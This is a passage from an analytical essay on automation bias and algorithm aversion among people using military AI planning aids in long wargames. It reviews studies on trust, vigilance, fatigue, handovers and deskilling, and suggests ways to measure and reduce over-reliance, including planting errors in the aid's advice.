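They also report that cadets rejected the AI's correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 rounds, and 516 is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. If the advice was right in half of them, the cadets received correct advice about 258 times. Even if they had guessed their first answers, the advice would have contradicted them in only about 129 of those rounds. So in most of the 229 "rejections", the cadet was probably already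 right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer. The experiment may still have found some aversion, but 44% is not a believable estimate of it.

Better evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of a real AI system that recommends targets and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

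The study's abstract, which Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls this strong evidence of aversion, and Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias. The result is good evidence that these soldiers did not favor a machine's recommendations over a person's. It is weaker evidence about whether they trusted the machine too much or too little, because that depends on how often each source is right. If participants approved too many strikes regardless of the source, comparing the sources would not reveal it. Extra detail may make people more willing to accept bad recommendations as well as good ones.

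Behaviour in a real war might differ too. A reader commenting on Schneier's post quotes the study's passage on Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify targets in Gaza. According to the reports it cites, many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders order operators to approve anything above a certain score, the operators are following a rule, and it is the people who wrote the rule who may trust the system too much. The same applies to a wargame in which the organisers tell players to use the aid.

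Senior officers also say that their trust in AI has limits. Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026), and nearly 100 gave usable answers (Lushenko, *Trust but verify*, 2024). In this conjoint experiment, each officer read nine descriptions of a new military AI system and rated their trust in it. The system's features varied at random between descriptions, so Lushenko could estimate the effect of each feature separately. The table shows some of the average effects on a scale from 0 to 1.

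| Change in the description | Change in stated trust |
|---|---|
| Fewest to most civilian deaths | −0.31 |
| Moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| Shared human and machine control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| Used for strikes to used for collecting intelligence | +0.07 |
| Medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

The officers did not trust a system more when an adversary had also adopted it, so fear of falling behind seems to have had little influence on their answers.

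Lushenko defines trust as expecting a technology to perform reliably, but civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on the officers' trust. One officer said they distrusted fielding a system that could kill a thousand civilians to save two soldiers. That officer was judging whether anyone should use the system, which is weak evidence of whether they would believe its map. The officers also made no decisions with an AI, and Skitka's study of students shows that people's opinion of an aid can differ greatly from the way they use it.

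Lushenko ran a follow-up survey of nearly 500 officer cadets in November 2023 and found them more trusting than the senior officers. The cadets were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed a lot to the mission. Junior officers on the night watch might therefore respond to a planning aid differently than the commander they brief at 08:00.

### Can a person make a good machine worse?

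Organisers often ask a person to approve a machine's recommendations as a safeguard. Whether this raises accuracy depends on how often the person spoils good advice as well as how often they correct bad advice:

team accuracy = (machine's accuracy × share of good advice kept) + (machine's error rate × share of bad advice corrected)

Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, and a person wrongly overrides 5% of its good advice and corrects 30% of its bad advice. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the person spoils 45 good ones and fixes 30 bad ones. The team is therefore right 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5% of the time, which is worse than the machine alone.

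To break even, the person has to correct 45% of the bad advice, because 5% of 900 good recommendations is the same number as 45% of 100 bad ones. Alternatively, a person who still corrects 30% can break even by overriding only 3.3% of the good advice. The required correction rate rises quickly as the machine improves:

| Machine alone | Team, with 5% of good advice overridden and 30% of bad advice corrected | Correction rate needed to match the machine |
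|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.5% | 12% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 20% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 45% |
| 95% | 91.8% | 95% |
| 97% | 93.1% | Impossible |

In this calculation, the person improves the results of a poor machine and worsens those of a good one. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations lost accuracy when the AI was better than the person, and gained accuracy when it wasn't. They also tended to lose on decisions and gain on creative tasks. These results don't mean that people do better without AI, because a team can do worse than the better partner and still do better than the other.

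The 30% correction rate is an assumption, but a plausible one. Skitka's students, who had an accurate gauge in front of them, avoided about 35% of the wrong instructions. The rate could be lower for many wargame decisions, because a commander who rejects a plan after seeing that the frigate can't arrive in time still has to find one that works.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In the 90% example, the review is worthwhile if following bad advice does more than 1.5 times as much harm as overriding good advice. If following bad advice could lose a destroyer and a needless override would cause an hour's delay, Blue should keep the officer's review, even though the team is right less often than the machine alone. But if the choice is between two similar patrol routes, Blue should accept the machine's answer and let the officer work on something else.

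The calculation assumes that the person's 30% applies to every kind of error. The figure may be much lower for the errors that matter most, because a person who reads the same faulty sonar report as the machine is likely to make the same mistake. The calculation also leaves out errors of omission, since nobody can correct advice the machine never gave.

### From the laboratory to a ten-day game

Compton and colleagues warned that wargame players may accept a computer's answer without question. The argument from the laboratory evidence to that conclusion runs as follows:

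1. In short computer tasks, people miss events that an aid misses and follow some of its wrong advice.
2. Experienced officers do the same.
3. High stakes don't stop them.
4. Colleagues don't reliably catch the mistakes.
5. People do the same when they know that the war is a game.
6. Players in a long wargame will therefore rely too much on their aids.

The laboratory results strongly support the opening premise, but the size of the effect depends on the aid. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, while Skitka's aid was wrong or silent for 12 events in 100. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets' 8.3% may therefore underestimate the error rate with a planning aid that has worked well all week. Wood, Robbins and colleagues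 (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, add that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another. A rate measured with an aircraft-recognition aid is therefore a poor estimate for software that ranks supply routes.

Expertise seems to reduce some errors without eliminating them. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but they were students aged about 22, with no experience of command. Professional pilots also made both kinds of error when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested them in simulated flights with computer displays in the cockpit. A wargame player with 20 years' experience of destroyers may have used the planning aid for only two days. Naval experience should help the player notice an absurd plan, but it is less useful for knowing when the aid's map tends to be wrong.

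The evidence on stakes is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making some pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this link only after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The Israeli soldiers grew more cautious about the machine as the potential harm to civilians increased, but they knew that nobody would die.

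People have made both mistakes in real operations, with lives at stake. The *Vincennes* crew rejected a correct identification, and fifteen years later Patriot air-defence missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the Patriot accidents partly to errors in the automated identification systems and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. These cases show that high stakes don't eliminate either mistake, but they can't show how common the mistakes are.

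Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and follow wrong instructions. If each member of a pair independently missed 41% of such events, as students did in the earlier experiment, both would miss only 17% of them. The crews showed no such improvement, perhaps because both people were relying on the same aid. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events.

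A wargame staff is larger than a crew of two, and its members look at different screens. Blue's logistics officer, for example, might know a port is closed when the planning aid lists it as open. But a bigger staff makes it easier for each person to assume someone else has checked, and a junior officer may hesitate to contradict a plan the commander likes. An experiment with two people can't show which of these effects is stronger.

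The students, cadets and soldiers in these experiments knew that their aircraft and targets weren't real, and the students still relied too heavily on the aid. Wargame players' knowledge that they are in a game therefore weakens the argument less than it first appears to. Generalizing from any of these simulations to a real war is a larger step.

Players may trust a display because they assume the game's designers wouldn't let the software mislead them, a reason that commanders in a real war don't have. If the map shows no mines, these players may conclude there are none. That can be a reasonable guess about the game, but in the log it looks the same as automation bias. Other players may expect the umpires to plant traps and check far more than they would at sea.

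Asking players afterwards may not show whether they checked the aid's advice. Pilots in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues tended to remember seeing evidence that they would have expected but that had not been there. A player who followed the aid into the mined port might sincerely recall checking the patrol reports. Analysts can compare the player's account with a record of which reports the player opened before giving the order.

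The premises make it likely that some players in a long wargame will rely too much on their aids and others too little, but don't give a rate for either. Control staff could estimate one for their own game by withholding a few alerts, planting a few wrong recommendations, and switching the aid off during some watches for comparison. Too many of these faults would spoil the game, but a small number gives only a rough estimate. If players fell for 5 out of 12, the estimate would be 42%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 72%.

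## How long duration affects human monitoring, and what helps

A watch officer who checks every automated recommendation on the first morning of a ten-day game may check very few by the ninth night. Attention fades within a single watch, tiredness builds up over days, and some information is lost at each handover. People also lose practice at tasks that a machine does for them. The remedy depends on which of these has happened. A short break can restore attention, but it can't restore an officer's skill at planning a convoy by hand.

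The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, air traffic records and hospital studies. None of it comes from a wargame, and few of the experiments ran for more than a day.

### Attention within a watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips on their radar screens as a patrol went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best length for a radar operator's shift, as Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. His participants watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far.

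In one experiment with two-hour monitoring sessions, participants' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review that applies this research to tank crews, reports that many later experiments found the same pattern, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. As with an alarm, a person's sensitivity might fall or their threshold for reporting a signal might rise. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), which covers 75 years of research, finds that people often raise their threshold, perhaps because they expect too many signals at first and gradually learn how rare they are. The evidence for lost sensitivity is more disputed. People may also stop paying attention for a while, and a brighter symbol on the map would do little to help then. Researchers can easily mistake these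 lapses for either of the other causes.

How much performance declines over time depends on the task. In an experiment for the FAA, 48 men watched a simulated radar display for two hours. Those with four or eight targets on the screen noticed changes as quickly at the end as at the beginning, while those with 16 became steadily slower. In some other experiments, people watching between six and 36 sources showed little or no decline over several hours but missed many signals throughout.

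Mackworth's participants recovered after a half-hour break or even a telephone call. Feedback on their performance also helped, but urging them to pay attention made no difference. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline, though the interruptions took up about a tenth of the watch.

Blue's lone watch officer works an eleven-hour night shift, several times longer than the people in these experiments worked, and has nobody to cover a half-hour break. Splitting the night between two officers would help them stay attentive, but it would add a handover.

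### Fatigue across days

In *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance*, Angus and Heslegrave (1985) kept 12 students awake and working for 54 hours. The students played duty officers in a simulated brigade command post, where they read messages, answered questions about them and moved pins on a map. Between messages, they took tests of reasoning and attention.

| Task | Score after one night without sleep, compared with the start | Score after two nights |
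|---|---|---|
| Pressing the right key for each unit | 76% | 43% |
| Logical reasoning | 57% | 26% |
| Coding and decoding | 72% | 41% |
| Listening for signals | 66% | 38% |

On the first three tasks, the students mostly slowed down, giving far fewer correct answers per minute but not many more wrong ones. Their scores fell sharply in the hours after midnight, held steady through the next day and fell again on the second night. A game director who saw them at noon might not have expected the second drop.

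Earlier studies, which tested people less often, found key-pressing scores of about 90% after one night. Angus and Heslegrave think people can rouse themselves for an occasional test. If so, a short test at 03:00 would make a watch officer look more alert than they are.

Wargame players are more likely to sleep too little each night than to go two nights without sleep. *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (Van Dongen et al., 2003) limited some volunteers to four or six hours in bed for 14 nights. Their performance worsened steadily until it matched that of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, but they were largely unaware of the decline. By the second week, asking players whether they are all right to carry on is therefore a weak check.

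There is less evidence about military software. In *The Effect of Accumulated Sleep Loss on Usability* (Fidock, Johnson and Stokes, 2015), 13 military participants used a simulated command system during a period that included one sleepless night and two nights of five hours' sleep. They worked less efficiently, but their effectiveness did not change. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors.

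In an experiment with 32 engineering students, tired students relied less on a machine than rested ones did. Each student managed a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults, once during the day and once between 04:00 and 08:00, after more than 20 hours awake. Near the end of the second session, after 36 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Seven of the 16 students who received it during the day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night.

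The sleepy students also checked more of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis (97% compared with 92%) and took about three seconds longer over it. They may have taken more care because they knew they were tired. But they responded more slowly on a side task, and the work was fairly light. An officer during a night battle may have no time for extra care.

### What gets lost at handover

US air traffic controllers brief their replacements from a checklist. Even so, *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) reports an analysis in which 15% to 18% of controllers' errors happened in each of the first three ten-minute periods after a change of controller.

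That may partly reflect how long controllers work, so it is not clear evidence that handovers are dangerous. If every controller worked for exactly an hour, about 17% of errors would fall in each ten-minute period by chance alone. Everyone who takes over a position works the first ten minutes, but fewer people are still there after an hour and a half. The analysis had no figures for time worked, so it couldn't separate this effect from confusion after a handover.

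Bailey and colleagues' account of what can go wrong is more useful to a wargame. A new controller has to understand the outgoing controller's plan before making another one. The old plan may depend on something that hasn't happened yet, such as turning an aircraft in ten minutes. A controller who takes over with only a general feel for the traffic may never learn about the turn, because nothing on the screen shows it.

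Blue has the same problem at 08:00. The map shows the submarine north of the strait, but not that the watch officer meant to bring it back at 08:30 if it found nothing. The officer should hand over intentions and deadlines as well as positions. The commander could then repeat the plan back, and the officer could stay for the first few orders. Controllers usually stay for less than 30 seconds, but a commander returning after twelve hours will probably need longer.

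Hospitals have tested more structured handovers. In *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover*, rescue crews reported facts to a children's emergency department in a standard order. Fifteen minutes later, doctors remembered an average of 8.85 key facts, compared with 7.60 before the change. *Impact of Education on Trauma Patients' Handover Quality* followed 438 patients through 52 handover sessions. After training, staff left out 6% of patients, down from 18%, and the average handover took 1.58 minutes, up from 1.22. These are before-and-after comparisons, so something else may have contributed, but in a wargame, briefings that took 30% longer would be worthwhile if staff overlooked fewer ships.

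Teams also lose information between handovers. *Investigating Temporal Implications of Information Transition* describes four teams of eight in a simulated submarine control room. The teams lost information at every step from the equipment to the final listener, and the longest delays came when one person passed it to another. Blue's commander should therefore read the change log as well as hear about it.

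### Losing touch with automated work

When automation fails, the person in charge may not know enough about the situation to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this "out-of-the-loop" problem with a navigation task that an expert system had partly or fully taken over. After the system failed, slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris think the main cause was the change from working out answers to passively receiving them.

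In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people do a demanding control task with different parts of it automated. People benefited most when the machine carried out the chosen actions, but only while it worked. After it failed, they recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

The life-support experiment had a similar result among tired people. Half of the students had an aid that diagnosed faults and, once they approved, made the repairs. When the researchers switched the aids off for the last 40 minutes, these students took longer to identify faults at night than during the day. Students whose aid had only diagnosed faults did not show this slowdown.

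A person can also lose the skill itself. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the second set of examinations came only a few months after the first.

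An officer who struggles when the planning aid fails may not know where the ships are, or may have forgotten how to plan a route. Control staff can tell which by giving the officer a full briefing and another route to plan. If the officer now does well, he or she had not known where the ships were. Ten days is probably too short for an experienced planner to forget how to plan a route, but a newcomer who has only done it with the aid may never have learned.

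### Trust after a good run and after a failure

The seven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis during the day had been checking less and less. On average they checked 75.5% of the readings they needed, but only 61.5% for the wrong diagnosis. The nine who caught the error had averaged 94.9%, and they checked every reading for the wrong diagnosis.

A run of 36 correct diagnoses is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. With 95% confidence, it rules out only error rates above about 8%, so the aid could still be wrong about once in every 13 diagnoses. It is also little evidence of how the aid will perform in new conditions. For example, an aid that has planned well during a week of clear skies may fail on the first cloudy day.

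People can overreact to an algorithm's mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

Suppose Blue's aid gives 200 good recommendations and then a bad one. A simple estimate of its error rate is:

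(errors + 1) ÷ (recommendations + 2)

This gives about 0.5% before the mistake and 1% after it. In the earlier example, a check took one minute and an uncaught error wasted three hours. The average time saved by a check therefore rises from 0.9 minutes to 1.8, so checking is worthwhile again. The mistake is a reason to switch the aid off only if its cause will recur. For example, if the aid ignored cloud, Blue should stop using it for infrared weapons on cloudy days but keep using it for fuel.

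Trust may also fall too quickly for anyone to adjust the machine's role. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) describes a computer model in which trust built up during half an hour of strike planning, then collapsed under high uncertainty before the oversight rules could smoothly reduce the AI's authority. No people took part, so the collapse follows from the model's equations and the numbers chosen for them. The result is still a reason to decide before the game what the staff will do by hand if they stop trusting the aid.

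### Changing how the advice appears

One remedy is to make people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose ingredient substitutes for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

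Global 21's analysts used a version of this when they kept their own findings separate from the AI's. If it added a minute to each of 40 daily decisions, Blue's staff would spend an extra 40 minutes a day. They could save most of that time by doing it only for decisions where a mistake might lose a ship.

Explanations can increase over-reliance on a model's answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people who used a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made participants rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

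This suggests showing Blue's commander a source to check, such as the 10:40 sonar report, instead of a paragraph on why the plan is sound. Checking a source takes longer than reading the paragraph, and the source helps only if the commander opens it or at least notices that it is old.

A stated confidence takes only a second or two to read, but the research on alerts showed that people can be very inefficient at combining even accurate confidence figures with their own judgement. A figure such as "80%" is most useful if the staff have agreed in advance what they will do differently at 60%.

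### Changing the work and the training

Making people accountable has had mixed results. It had no significant effect on the airline pilots described earlier, but *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The effect may depend on what people are accountable for. For example, a commander who complains only about late orders gives the watch a reason to skip checks.

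Periodic manual control has better evidence behind it. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people flew a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engines. They caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes of the 90-minute experiment, and afterwards they caught significantly more failures than before. Blue's staff could do the same by planning one convoy by hand each day, which would also keep them in practice.

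Another approach is to let people see the machine fail during training. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people in a process-control simulation. Those who had experienced rare failures in training later checked the aid more thoroughly, though still not completely. Varying the aid's reliability during practice may work for a similar reason, since people in the 1993 flight experiment monitored better when reliability kept changing. Trainers could run one hour with a reliable aid and one with an unreliable aid, then tell trainees honestly how reliable the aid will be in the game.

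General training in AI may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases in 75 minutes with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

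A second check helps only if it is independent, which may be why the two-person crews described earlier did no better than individuals. The second person should work from different data, such as the patrol reports instead of the aid's map, and answer before hearing what the first person thinks.

Not everything needs a second check. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) compared the usual practice of reading every scan twice with a system in which AI assigned the riskiest scans two readings and the rest one. Radiologists using the AI system, who could see its findings, detected more cancers with 44% fewer readings (*Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial*). Blue could likewise reserve its second officer for decisions that might lose a ship.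 But an aid that has the situation wrong may also misjudge which decisions are risky, so the officer should check a few of the "safe" ones at random.

### Planting errors in a game

To measure over-reliance in their own game, control staff might plant 20 errors in the aid's advice over ten days, such as a closed port listed as open or a frigate with the wrong speed. For each error, the player should have access to evidence that would reveal it before they have to act. The log would record whether the player opened that evidence and whether they followed or rejected the advice. Staff should also count how often the player rejected good advice, because someone who rejects everything will catch all 20 errors.

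If a player catches 10 of the 20 errors, the 95% interval for the true catch rate runs from about 27% to 73%. One game gives even weaker evidence of a change over time. A player might catch seven of the first ten errors and three of the last ten, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time if the player's true catch rate stayed the same.

Combining games narrows the interval, but by less than the total number of errors suggests. If players catch 50 of 100 errors and each catch is independent, the interval is 40% to 60%. But if five players face 20 errors each, some will be more careful than others, so catches by the same player won't be independent. If a tenth of the variation comes from such differences between players, the 100 errors carry about as much information as 34 independent ones, and the interval is about 33% to 67%. It is therefore better to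 add players than to plant more errors for the same players.

Planting more errors also changes the behavior being measured. People detect frequent signals better than rare ones, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that practice with frequent signals improves their performance even after the signals become rare. If the aid makes 40 recommendations a day and gets 2% wrong, planting two more errors a day raises its error rate to about 7%. Players would be right to trust it less, and their catch rate would be a poor guide to how they treat the normal aid.

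That side effect is useful if the aim is to keep people alert. Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them, which is the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's participants. A wargame could do this on quiet nights, but players who get immediate feedback will know that tests are under way, so staff shouldn't use the same events to estimate how they normally behave.

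Expecting a trick can also change how people play. *I spent a day learning about wargaming* (Nicholls, 2026) describes terrorist-attack exercises in which the first crews to arrive already expect another incident, not because anyone has told them about it but because they know what such exercises are for. Wargame players who know that the aid contains traps may likewise spend their time looking for them instead of fighting Red.

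Keeping planted errors completely secret causes a different problem. If one sinks a destroyer and Blue loses, the organisers learn little about Blue's war plan, and players who later find out why they lost may feel cheated and distrust the next game's map. The organisers could tell everyone at the start that some tools may be wrong, without saying how many errors there will be or when. If a player accepts a planted error, an umpire could stop the resulting order before it affects the war, then explain it after the game. This protects the result but may still delay a real order, so staff should avoid planting errors just before a battle.

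A game meant to test a war plan should probably keep planted errors out of live play. Staff could instead give the watch officers 20 saved situations, some with bad advice, at the end of a shift. At a minute each, the test would take 20 minutes and couldn't cause losses in the game. The officers would know it was a test and would probably check more carefully than they had at 03:00, so any errors they still missed would be the first ones to fix.
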